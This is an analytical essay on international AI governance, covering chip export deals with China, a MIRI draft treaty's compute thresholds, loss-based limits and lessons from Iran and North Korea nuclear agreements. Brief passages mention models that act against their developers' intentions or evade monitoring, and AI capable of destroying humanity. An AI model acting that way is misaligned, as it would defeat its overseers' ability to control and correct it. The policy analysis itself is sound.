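In December 2025 Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the much more powerful H200, with 25% of the proceeds going to the United States (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs American export controls, set out the detailed terms in January in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). It would consider licences case by case. Nvidia could ship to China at most half as many H200s as it had shipped to customers in the United States, and could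 not delay any American order. An independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment, and the buyer had to screen anyone using the chips remotely. The government collected its share through a 25% import duty as the chips passed through the United States.

Apart from restrictions on military uses and users, none of these terms limits what a Chinese developer may train. The aim was commercial. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, said in a bureau statement that the sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

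Deliveries were slow. Kessler told Congress in mid-July that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China let in the first chips in August, for ByteDance and Tencent, but most of each company's allowance of up to 100,000 had to stay outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in its third quarter but announced in November that it had stopped shipping them (Bloomberg, *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval*, 2026). Chief executive Jensen Huang, who was out of office at the time, has since returned and still defends licensed sales, according to EconoTimes' *NVIDIA’s Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026).

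By then China had been refusing most deliveries anyway. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown University researcher cited in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), thinks Beijing would rather build demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better American ones. This is a serious problem for anyone who hopes to trade chips for Chinese restraint. Beijing had watched Washington block, permit and renegotiate these sales within a year, so it had good reason to doubt a promise of future supply.

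### Chips for Peace

In 2024 Cullen O'Keefe proposed a general version of such a deal, called "Chips for Peace". The name refers to Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 plan to share civilian nuclear technology while discouraging its military use. Under O'Keefe's proposal, member states would regulate their own frontier AI, share the benefits of AI broadly and jointly restrict the supply of chips and other essential inputs to non-members (Hatz, 2025, *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*).

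The commitments depend on each other. If outsiders could buy chips freely, they could build the systems that members had agreed to regulate. If members kept the benefits to themselves, outsiders would see the agreement as just a cartel. If members did not regulate their own developers, they would have little standing to ask anyone else to show restraint.

American policy has sometimes come close to parts of this. President Biden's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have capped most countries at about 50,000 advanced chips, and governments could have doubled their cap by aligning their export controls and technology security with those of the United States. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).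 The UAE has since received its chips with no publicly known duty to regulate frontier AI.

Atoms for Peace is a mixed precedent. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it. Both countries understood that India would use the reactor peacefully, but India used it to make the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test. AI chips are even easier to divert because they can switch between permitted and forbidden work.

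China may also see such a club as a way to keep it behind. In 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have put all dangerous nuclear work under an international authority. Boudreaux and colleagues, cited by Hatz, conclude that the Soviet Union rejected the plan because it appeared to cement American dominance. They expect rivals to see any AI proposal that locks in one country's lead as unfair.

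### Which benefits a payer can take back

Chips are only one benefit that could be offered in return for restraint. In a 2025 report on international benefit sharing, Claire Dennis and colleagues discuss sharing resources such as computing power, widening access to AI systems and transferring part of the financial proceeds. Those offering a benefit would want to know whether they could withdraw it after a violation, and whether it would help the recipient build what it had promised not to build.

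| Benefit | Can the payer withdraw it? | Does it add to the limited capability? |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips | Only future deliveries, repairs and software updates | Yes, directly |
| Hosted computing | Yes, at once | Yes, unless the host blocks large training runs |
| Use of a model on its developer's servers | Yes, at once | Somewhat, since the model can help with AI research |
| A copy of the model weights | No | Yes, since the recipient can modify and build on them |
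| Money | Only future payments | Indirectly, since it can buy chips and hire engineers |
| Safety knowledge | No | Sometimes |

The United States has just shown how a government can cut off hosted computing, in which a provider rents out chips that stay in its data centre. Since 19 November 2026 exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant computing power to Chinese companies. The threshold for "significant" is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works with. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. Running for 100 days at 40% of full speed, those chips would perform about 2.6 × 10^24 operations, less than a tenth as many as the 10,000-chip training run described earlier. Data centres that already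 exceed the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, according to Morrison Foerster.

The provider wants a benefit that it can switch off, but the recipient has to worry about losing it for reasons unrelated to its own conduct. As in the bargaining illustration, an unreliable provider has to offer more. Gulf states already face a related risk because they have committed heavily to a single supplier (Hancock 2026, *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*).

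Since 2019 the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan for states that lose their normal fuel supply through no fault of their own. A reserve of hosted computing could work similarly, with a neutral operator that could cut off a state only on grounds agreed in advance. The reserve would have to be in a country that neither the United States nor China could easily pressure, and few such countries have large data centres.

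Safety knowledge is an attractive thing to offer in return for restraint, since each side gains if the other avoids accidents, but sharing it can be difficult. Hatz cites a study by Jeffrey Ding of American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China, which found that sharing the more complex technologies required close technical contact and a high degree of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Hatz also describes a model by Stafford and colleagues in which investment in safety can raise the overall risk, because developers then release immature systems sooner.

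### The dispute over the nuclear analogy

Some specialists think nuclear nonproliferation is the wrong place to look for lessons about AI. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, compare the nuclear regime to an export cartel, which works only if its members control something that nobody else can get without them. Plutonium and enriched uranium meet that condition, but Horowitz and Kahn think nothing in AI does.

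Chips come closest, and Horowitz and Kahn accept that a handful of firms dominate their supply. One of them, TSMC, depends on machines from a single Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have moved advanced chips into China in large numbers, export controls give Chinese firms a strong incentive to develop substitutes, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs. Developers can also copy a finished model any number of times, and many have commercial reasons to distribute it widely.

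Horowitz and Kahn's more fundamental argument is that AI and nuclear weapons are useful in different ways. A state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even a crude weapon changes how other states treat it. AI is useful across the whole economy, and its value rises gradually with performance. If freely available models a little behind the frontier are good enough for most businesses, armies and criminals, then controlling the few companies at the frontier will not prevent most of the uses that matter. They would rather build on the bodies that already set standards for medicines, aviation and telecommunications.

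Other critics focus on who builds AI. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons 2026) compares the heads of AI companies to an American president, who can order a nuclear launch alone. A company head can decide to release a model to millions of people, some of whom may use it to cause serious harm. Gibbons quotes Panda and LaRoche, who argue in *Foreign Affairs* (2026) that nothing in the nuclear world compares to releasing such a powerful capability for anyone to use and improve. Governments also agree less about the danger of AI. *Do We Want an “IAEA for AI”?* (Wasil 2024) notes that the atomic bombings made the nuclear threat plain to everyone, while experts still argue about when and how AI might cause a catastrophe.

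Supporters of chip controls reply that a limit on frontier training has to cover only the largest training runs, not stop every dangerous use of AI. Those runs still need huge numbers of advanced chips. Horowitz and Kahn suggested in 2025 that this need might change, but companies have not behaved as if it had. ABC News cites an International Energy Agency estimate that five large technology firms spent over $400 billion on capital investment in 2025 and would spend about 75% more in 2026.

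The evidence on leakage supports the critics, at least for recent controls. *‘Troubling and potentially telling’* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Huang admitted to Congress that some Nvidia chips had ended up in China. According to Technopolis News, every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's banned Blackwell chips. But some of that training may have happened in data centres outside China, which the November rule now covers. China also never agreed to these controls and has strong reasons to evade them. A state that accepted limits in return for benefits would admit inspectors and could lose those benefits if they caught it cheating, so leakage under export controls is probably a poor guide to how well an agreed limit would work.

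Even Horowitz and Kahn accept that chip controls can delay competitors. They consider a delay inadequate for nonproliferation, which is meant to last indefinitely, but it may be enough for the pacing Amodei proposes, which aims only to gain an extra year or two of research. Wasil likewise argues that international agreements should make time for safety research rather than delay advanced AI permanently.

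The general usefulness of AI is a harder problem, because states would want more in return for restraint. A state that gives up nuclear weapons can still have nuclear power, while a state that gave up AI altogether would sacrifice much of its economic future. The side offering compensation could offer less if the deal limited only the largest training runs and let the recipient use models trained elsewhere. The recipient would then depend on foreign companies for a technology that its economy and army might come to rely on.

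An agreement cannot recall weights that a company has already published, because others can keep copies. Governments would therefore need authority over their private developers before a model is released, and preferably before its training starts.

Critics point out that AI has no agreed line between safe and dangerous systems. Röhrlich, a historian of the IAEA, replies in *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that nuclear technology did not come with such a line either. Most proliferation crises centred on disagreements about where that line lay, and states settled on the rules they were willing to accept, which were not always the most foolproof.

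## Writing limits that both sides read the same way

Iran made nuclear deals in 2003, 2004 and 2026. In each case, the parties understood the agreed wording differently, and the deal collapsed within about a year. James Acton co-directs the nuclear policy programme at the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank in Washington. In *The Latest Iran Deal Ignores the Lessons of the Past* (2026), he concludes from these deals that vague agreements generally fail, while precise ones can succeed even if they permit more than the other side would like.

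### Three short deals with Iran

In 2003, just over a year after Iran's secret nuclear programme became public, France, Germany and the United Kingdom persuaded Iran to suspend "all uranium enrichment" activities. Iran said it could keep making centrifuge parts and uranium hexafluoride, the gas that goes into centrifuges, as long as it did not enrich anything. The Europeans thought it had promised to stop that work too, and the deal collapsed in less than a year. The disagreement mattered because a state that builds centrifuges and stockpiles gas during a suspension is closer to a bomb when the suspension ends.

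The same governments reached a second deal with Iran in 2004. This time they defined the suspended activities in more detail, but Iran also promised to negotiate a further agreement containing "objective guarantees" that its programme was peaceful. The Europeans took "objective guarantees" to mean that Iran would give up enrichment permanently. Iran considered enrichment its right and refused, and the deal collapsed the following year.

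The United States and Iran signed a memorandum on 17 June 2026 meant to end the war they had been fighting since February. American officials dictated its 14 points to reporters by phone that day, according to CBS News' *Read the 14 points of the agreement between Iran and the U.S* (2026). In paragraph 9, as transcribed in Naharnet's *Full text of US-Iran memorandum of understanding* (2026), Iran promised to "maintain the current status quo of its nuclear program" until the two sides reached a final deal. The text does not define the status quo. Acton asks whether Iran could dig out its buried enriched uranium and call the work environmental protection or better security. Washington would have objected, but the text did not clearly rule it out. Inspectors could not supply a baseline either, because Iran was keeping them out of the bombed sites.

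The memorandum broke down within a month, but probably not because of its nuclear wording. *What remains of the Iran deal as fighting rages* (Krauss, 2026), an Associated Press report, traces the collapse mainly to the clause on the Strait of Hormuz, which carries about a fifth of the world's oil. Iran had promised its "best efforts" to give commercial ships safe passage, "with no charge for 60 days only". Iran read this as a right to manage the traffic and perhaps charge tolls later, while the United States insisted that the strait stay open and free, as it was before the war. The United States set up another route along Oman's coast, and Iran attacked ships that used it. In July, the United States resumed air strikes and its naval blockade.

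The memorandum expired on 17 August, before the planned peace talks had begun. Trump said Iran was unwilling to make the kind of deal needed, and Iran's foreign ministry blamed American violations, according to MercoPress' *The Washington-Tehran memorandum expires without talks ever having opened* (2026). Under paragraph 13, talks on the nuclear issues could start only once the parties had begun carrying out other provisions, including the one on the Strait of Hormuz, so the nuclear wording was never really tested. The Hormuz clause is a better example of Acton's rule, although two countries that both wanted control of the strait might have fought over it however the clause was worded.

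### When vagueness gets a signature

An unnamed Trump administration official defended the memorandum's loose wording by telling critics that the understandings between the two governments mattered more than the document. Acton replies that Iran may or may not keep its written promises but will almost certainly ignore unwritten ones.

A stronger defence of vague wording is that negotiators write vaguely because they disagree, and may have to choose between a vague text and none. If the Europeans had insisted in 2003 on a ban on making centrifuge parts, Iran might have refused to suspend anything. The vague deals also got Iran to sign a protocol in December 2003 that gave the IAEA wider access, and to put off resuming enrichment until early 2006. Because the parties wrote vaguely where they disagreed most, we cannot tell from Acton's cases whether the wording or the underlying disagreement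 did the damage. Iran's election of a more confrontational president in 2005 is another possible cause.

Acton's example of a precise agreement is the 2015 Iran deal, which set out limits, checks and benefits in 159 pages. Shortly before Trump withdrew from the deal, American intelligence judged that Iran was keeping to it. But the negotiators could be that precise only because Iran's opponents had already accepted that it would enrich some uranium. Acton acknowledges that if Washington demands precise limits now, Iran will want an equally precise timetable for sanctions relief, and probably a larger programme than Washington would like.

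Some vague texts have lasted, such as the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972, in which the United States acknowledged the Chinese position that Taiwan is part of China without saying that it agreed. The wording has survived for more than fifty years, partly because it does not require anyone to do anything in particular. The managers of Iran's centrifuge workshops, by contrast, needed to know the day after the 2003 deal whether to keep working. Negotiators can probably leave an agreement's ultimate aims vague, but not its rules for engineers' immediate work.

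A promise to "suspend frontier training" would raise the same problem. Developers would ask whether they could still build data centres, collect training data, try new methods on small models or improve the models they already had. Each of these would leave a developer better prepared to resume training, as making centrifuge parts did for Iran with enrichment.

### What an AI agreement could limit

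| Limit on | What the parties would count | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Chips, in H100-equivalents | What the owner uses them for |
| Training compute | FLOP used in a training run | Better methods, and computing done after training |
| Measured capabilities | Scores on agreed tests | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Kinds of research | Projects and techniques | Research passed off as ordinary engineering |
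| Deployment | Models released, and to whom | A developer's own use of an unreleased model |

Capabilities are closest to what the parties fear. But nobody can reliably predict them before a model is trained, so a limit on capabilities takes effect only once there are weights that someone could steal or copy. A limit on deployment takes effect even later, and it would let a developer use an unreleased model to automate AI research, which most worried the signers of *Pacing the Frontier*.

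A limit on training compute can take effect earlier, because a developer can estimate a run's total FLOP in advance. That estimate also doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of how dangerous the model is. A cap on chips takes effect earliest, but it would restrict ordinary commercial use along with frontier training.

Even if the parties limit only training, the number of chips each side holds determines how quickly it could break the limit. A data centre with 100,000 H100s working at 40% of full speed performs 4 × 10^19 operations a second, so it could complete a run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. That is much shorter than the breakout time in the Iran deal, which was a matter of months, so negotiators who allow large data centres to keep operating would have to rely on constant monitoring.

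### A worked example

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out a detailed draft treaty. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that expects superhuman AI built with present methods to end in catastrophe. The treaty would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. That is far stricter than the pacing Amodei proposes, but negotiators with milder aims could keep much of the structure and raise the numerical limits.

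The draft defines superintelligence as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, which no inspector could safely test for. Scher and colleagues therefore add a rule that presumes anyone who exceeds the draft's limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. Inspectors would only have to establish what a developer did, and could avoid the kind of argument about peaceful purposes that caused the 2004 Iran deal to collapse.

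The limits work as follows:

- Developers may train models freely with up to 10^22 FLOP.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, they must report a run in advance, use only approved techniques and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Training above 10^24 FLOP is banned.
- Post-training, which means further training of a model after its initial training, is banned above 10^23 FLOP.
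- Owners must keep any cluster of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents in a declared facility. Each country has 120 days to submit a register of these clusters and must then update it at least every 90 days.

These thresholds are low. The Chinese company DeepSeek used about 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train its V3 model, three times the proposed maximum, and the 10,000-chip run in the introduction would use 35 times the maximum. By mid-2025, between 50 and 100 models already exceeded it. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and they expect better methods to produce more capable models with the same compute.

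Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At about 10^15 FLOP a second each and 40% of full speed, they perform

16 × 0.4 × 10^15 = 6.4 × 10^15 FLOP a second

At that rate, it takes about 18 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and about five years to reach 10^24. Scher and colleagues get 7.3 days and two years because they assume developers would use faster, less precise arithmetic and keep the chips busy half the time. On either estimate, an unregistered cluster could do a training run that its owner should have reported within weeks, but a banned run would take years. Ten hidden clusters working together could cut the two years to about ten weeks, so the draft also restricts research into training models on scattered chips.

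Several definitions rule out likely excuses. A developer might argue that operations on shorter numbers should count for less, so the draft counts either the total number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, have fast connections or work together over a network, so the owner can't avoid registration just by moving them into separate rooms.

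Even so, the draft contains an ambiguity much like the one in the 2003 Iran deal. Its articles ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP for any model, but according to the commentary, the ban is meant only for models that existed when the agreement took effect. A company that spends 5 × 10^23 FLOP on a new model's initial training and another 2 × 10^23 on post-training would break the rule under the articles but not under the commentary. Neither the definitions nor the article on training settles whether several smaller runs on the same model count as one.

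The parties would also need a rule for small overruns. Scher and colleagues cite the 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty as a precedent for numerical limits. It capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Because nobody can predict the size of an explosion exactly, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed that one or two slight, unintended breaches a year would not count as violations. A training run can also use more compute than planned, for example if engineers must repeat part of it after a fault.

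### How better methods erode a compute limit

A fixed compute limit becomes looser over time, because developers learn to train equally capable models with less compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a developer that stays just within the 10^24 FLOP limit will be able to match the capability of the introduction's 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP run in a little over three years.

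The parties would have to divide the limit by three every year to hold capabilities constant. After about four years it would reach 10^22 FLOP, which 16 unregistered H100s can perform in one to three weeks. If the parties cut the cluster limit at the same rate, it would fall to about a fifth of an H100, or roughly the power of a home computer. The draft therefore restricts research as well as compute.

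A small experiment suggests that the erosion may be slower. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined model designs and public datasets from different years between 2019 and 2025, trained models on each combination and compared their scores on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Better data cut the compute needed by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Together, these gains would amount to a factor of about 44 over six years, or 1.9 a year. At that rate, the limit would take about seven years to fall to 10^22. But their largest runs used only 10^19 FLOP, and the gains may be different at the frontier.

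The result also makes research limits look harder to enforce, because companies have many ordinary reasons to clean and select data. The draft does cover data selection, but its limits apply to training methods that would "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" the compute required, according to MIRI's *Summary*. Two governments could easily disagree about what those adverbs mean. The list of approved techniques for larger runs is clearer, because anything not on it is forbidden.

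Progress is also uneven. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute required by a factor of 7.2, which is nearly two years of average progress in a single step.

Recent figures from OpenAI may show another jump. The company published the pretraining loss of 13 models, a measure of how badly a model predicts unseen text after its initial training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for the AI evaluation organisation METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) found that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Some of this may come from larger training runs, which a compute limit would cover, but the limit would not cover any part that comes from better methods.

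gw (2026), a pseudonymous poster on the forum LessWrong, offers a less dramatic explanation in *gw's Shortform*. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once, and it could also use the computing power that had built up in the meantime. On this account the fast decline may not last. An agreement with a fixed limit would still have a problem, because a developer could save up improvements for years and apply them all in a single permitted run. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports the philosopher Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve is a measurement artefact, and notes that OpenAI admitted the test data were limited.

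### Distillation and computing after training

In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the answers of a stronger one. The small model gains some of the stronger model's ability without repeating its training. In January 2025, DeepSeek released six smaller models that it had trained this way on about 800,000 examples prepared with its R1 model.

Distillation takes little compute. Training uses about six operations per parameter (one of the model's internal numbers) for each token (a word or piece of a word). Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 5 billion tokens of a teacher model's answers therefore takes about 6 × 30 billion × 5 billion, or 9 × 10^20 FLOP, which is less than a tenth of the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. Distillation can't easily produce a model better than its teacher, but it can spread the abilities of existing models to developers that could never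 have trained those models themselves.

Developers can also improve a model after its initial training through reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and software adjusts it to make successful attempts more likely. Another technique is to let a finished model use more computing power on each question. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that capabilities began to improve faster at about the time developers adopted both techniques. One of its four measures showed no acceleration, possibly because it allowed models only five attempts and no outside tools.

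The MIRI draft counts reinforcement learning as training but sets no limit on the computing power a finished model uses to answer questions. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that such a limit would require more invasive controls, which is one reason they want to stop before anyone trains a dangerous model.

### Limiting loss instead of compute

A limit based on loss would not erode in the same way, because loss also reflects better methods and data. In November 2026, Pachocki proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use loss as a shared measure for safety standards. They could agree not to go beyond a certain level until they could better understand and monitor their models.

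Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea but pointed out several problems. The main one, he writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), is that loss does not capture the gains from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of overall capability, according to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026). GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored only 137, so a loss limit would have stopped the weaker model first.

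Kaplan also warned that a developer could make its loss look worse without weakening the model, as reported in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026). And if an agreement limited only pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions. The Washington Treaty of 1922 had a similar effect. It limited the number of battleships but not of cruisers up to 10,000 tons, so naval powers competed in building such cruisers.

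Loss is a precise number, but two companies can't yet compare their results. Faisal (2026) points out in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each company measures loss on its own data and in its own units. If the parties set a limit on loss without agreeing on a common test, they would repeat the mistake of "objective guarantees". But a common test needs text that no developer has trained on, so somebody would have to keep that text secret from all developers.

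Kaplan also suggests tracking a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research. A treaty could use these measures to trigger a review but keep compute as the binding limit, because inspectors can check compute before a model exists.

### Who would change the thresholds

Any compute limit would need regular revision. Under the MIRI draft, a technical body would test new models and send proposed changes to an Executive Council, which would at first consist only of the United States and China. Either country could veto a change. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately change the training thresholds, the cluster limit or the boundaries of banned research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

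The veto makes it easy for the limits to become too loose. A fixed threshold restrains less as methods improve, so a country that benefits from this only has to block the correction. The parties could instead lower the threshold automatically each year unless both agreed to keep it. A veto would then let the stricter limit take effect, but the schedule could ban harmless work if progress were slower than expected.

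The emergency power could also cause a dispute. The draft lets each council member veto the technical body's decisions, but it also keeps emergency changes in force for thirty days, and it doesn't make clear whether a member can veto them during that time. If a member can, either country could cancel an urgent restriction on the day it was issued. If not, a single official could stop a country's largest training runs for a month, and nothing in the article prevents that official from reissuing the order when it lapses. The council can dismiss the official only if both countries agree.

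Other countries would have even less control. They would have to follow thresholds that Washington and Beijing could change without them. They usually wouldn't see the detailed test results behind the decision, because the draft keeps those secret by default.

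## Ordering the exchange so that neither side pays first

After the parties agree on the limits and the benefits, they still have to decide who acts first. The side that goes first, whether by dismantling its plants or by delivering the benefits, may get nothing in return. In the Agreed Framework of 1994, North Korea and the United States tried to solve this with a schedule of alternating steps spread over about nine years. North Korea stopped producing plutonium for eight of those years, but the agreement collapsed before either side had taken its most valuable steps.

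### The plutonium crisis

North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 but accepted IAEA safeguards only in 1992. It then declared about 90 grams of plutonium, which it said it had obtained by reprocessing damaged fuel rods once. Inspectors concluded that it had reprocessed fuel several times since 1989, according to GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1998), a report by the US Congress's auditors. North Korea refused special inspections at two sites and announced in 1993 that it would leave the treaty.

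In spring 1994 North Korea unloaded about 8,000 fuel rods from its small reactor at Yongbyon, destroying much of the evidence of how the reactor had run in earlier years. *North Korea Hinge Points* (Hecker and Serbin, 2021) estimates that the rods held 25 to 30 kilograms of plutonium. Siegfried Hecker is a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory who visited North Korea seven times. The small reactor could make about 6 kilograms of plutonium a year, but North Korea was also building two larger ones that could have made about 56 and 220 kilograms a year.

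The United States sought UN sanctions, reinforced its troops in South Korea and came close to considering an attack on Yongbyon. In June, former president Jimmy Carter went to Pyongyang and gave its leaders a way to back down without losing face, as Wit, Poneman and Gallucci (2004) recount in *Lessons From The Agreed Framework*. All three worked on the crisis as American officials, and Gallucci led the talks that produced the deal in October.

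### The schedule

The *Agreed Framework of 21 October 1994* (IAEA, 1994) ties most of North Korea's obligations to progress on two light-water reactors, which the United States promised to arrange by a target date of 2003. Light-water reactors produce waste that is harder to turn into weapons, and North Korea could not make the fuel for them itself.

| When | North Korea | The United States and its partners |
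|---|---|---|
| Within one month | Freezes its reactors and related plants under IAEA monitoring | |
| Within three months | Lowers barriers to trade and investment | Begin oil deliveries and lower barriers to trade and investment |
| Within six months | | Make "best efforts" to conclude a supply contract for the reactors |
| After the contract | Readmits routine inspections at sites outside the freeze | Build the reactors and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year |
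| When a "significant portion" of the reactor project is complete | Answers all the IAEA's questions about its past plutonium production | Deliver the key nuclear components, but only after North Korea has complied |
| Between that delivery and completion of the first reactor | Lets the stored fuel rods leave the country | Finish the first reactor and stop the oil |
| When both reactors are complete | Finishes dismantling its old reactors and plants | Finish the second reactor |

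The dates for removing the fuel rods come from an earlier GAO report, *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (1997). In the agreement itself, the two countries committed only to storing the rods safely and disposing of them without reprocessing in North Korea.

The most disputed provision delayed full inspection of North Korea's past nuclear work. South Korea resisted it because inspectors would not learn for years whether the North already had enough plutonium for a bomb. American negotiators accepted the delay because they cared more about stopping new plutonium production than about accounting for past production. According to an article published by the Arms Control Association, North Korea wanted the delay as leverage, because the United States would have to keep delivering what it had promised in order to get answers.

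### The consortium

The reactors would cost an estimated $4.6 billion, more than Washington was willing to pay. In March 1995 the United States, South Korea and Japan therefore set up a consortium, the Korean Peninsula Energy Development Organization (KEDO), to build them and supply the oil. According to Aoki's *KEDO* (2017), South Korea offered to pay 70% of the reactors' cost and Japan about $1 billion, which left several hundred million dollars uncovered. The United States led the effort to raise money for the oil. North Korea was supposed to repay the reactors' cost over 20 years without interest, though some KEDO members doubted that it would.

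KEDO also let governments without diplomatic relations cooperate. Its staff entered North Korea on KEDO identity cards instead of passports. South Korean engineers worked with North Koreans at the site every day, and KEDO's South Korean deputy director called the arrangement "a camouflaged inter-Korean dialogue".

### Late oil, slow reactors and secret enrichment

The oil deliveries were the first part of the deal to have problems. Weeks after the signing, Republicans hostile to the deal won both houses of Congress. The Clinton administration told Congress to expect the United States to pay $20 million to $30 million a year. But *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (Jones 1999), testimony by a GAO official, reports that 1.9 million tonnes of oil had cost $222 million by July 1999. At that average price, a full year's supply cost about $58 million, and contributions from other governments often failed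 to cover the difference. By spring 1997, KEDO had bought less than a fifth of the oil due by that October and could not pay for the rest.

By 1998 KEDO was $47 million in debt. North Korea accused Washington of breaking its promises and began maintenance at its frozen reprocessing plant, according to a U.S. Senate hearing record. Deliveries became more regular after that, partly because oil prices fell and members contributed more.

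The reactors fell much further behind. NTI's *Geumho-Jigu Light Water Reactor Site* records that KEDO broke ground in August 1997, started excavating for the reactor buildings in September 2001 and poured the first concrete in August 2002. By then the first reactor was unlikely to operate before 2008, according to the fact sheet *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*. Both sides contributed to the delay. North Korea sent a submarine into southern waters in 1996, fired a rocket over Japan in 1998 and withdrew its workers from the site in 2001 to demand more pay. Japanese officials held up the work over an environmental report that called the Sea of Japan the "East Sea".

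Washington barely carried out the political part of the deal. In January 1995 it lifted a ban on telephone links and took a few similar steps, then made further relief depend on other issues, such as the remains of American soldiers missing since the Korean War. It did not ease sanctions again until 2000. The two governments never opened the liaison offices they had planned.

North Korea kept its reactors frozen but did not cooperate fully with inspectors. It refused to let them install instruments on the reprocessing plant's waste tanks, which held evidence of past production, arguing that questions about the past belonged to a later stage. From 1995, the IAEA warned that it might lose the chance to verify the original declaration. North Korea also insisted on running some of the plant's separation equipment briefly each month, and was open that this was to keep it working in case the agreement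 collapsed. The IAEA allowed this with inspectors watching.

North Korea's secret activities were far more serious. While its plutonium plants stood idle, it obtained centrifuge starter kits from the network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan and bought materials abroad to build more centrifuges. It also continued weapon design research and helped Syria build a reactor suited to making plutonium, according to Hecker and Serbin.

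### The break

In October 2002 James Kelly, an American assistant secretary of state, went to Pyongyang and accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. At American urging, KEDO's board suspended oil shipments in November. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, restarted its reactor, left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and separated the plutonium from the 8,000 spent fuel rods. A year after suspending the oil shipments, KEDO also suspended work on the reactors it was building for North Korea. It closed down in 2006, the year of North Korea's first nuclear test.

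President Bush gave the simplest explanation for the Agreed Framework's collapse in March 2003, in a statement quoted in the Nautilus Institute's *DPRK Briefing Book*: "The United States honored its side of the agreement. North Korea didn't." The Agreed Framework did not mention enrichment, but it required North Korea to keep taking steps to implement a 1992 declaration with South Korea that banned both enrichment and reprocessing. Secret enrichment clearly broke that promise. But oil arrived late, the reactors fell behind schedule and the liaison offices never opened, so it is hard to accept that the United States fully honoured its side.

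Some critics had opposed the deal long before anyone found centrifuges. At a 1999 House hearing, *U.S. Policy Toward North Korea II*, the opening speaker complained that aid to North Korea, including food, had reached $645 million since 1995. There was also some evidence of misuse. State Department officials thought North Korea might have diverted about 5% of the oil. When the meters at its largest oil-burning plant failed for three months in 1999, reported consumption there rose sharply, then returned to normal after the repair.

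Other writers put more of the blame on Washington. *Did North Korea Cheat* questions whether the uranium accusation had enough credible evidence behind it. In 2010 North Korea showed Hecker's group a modern centrifuge plant, which confirmed the suspicion of a programme but did not show how far the work had got by 2002. *We Are Teetering on the Edge of a Hinge Point*, an essay published by the Berggruen Institute, describes the programme at that time as "fledgling" and probably without any highly enriched uranium.

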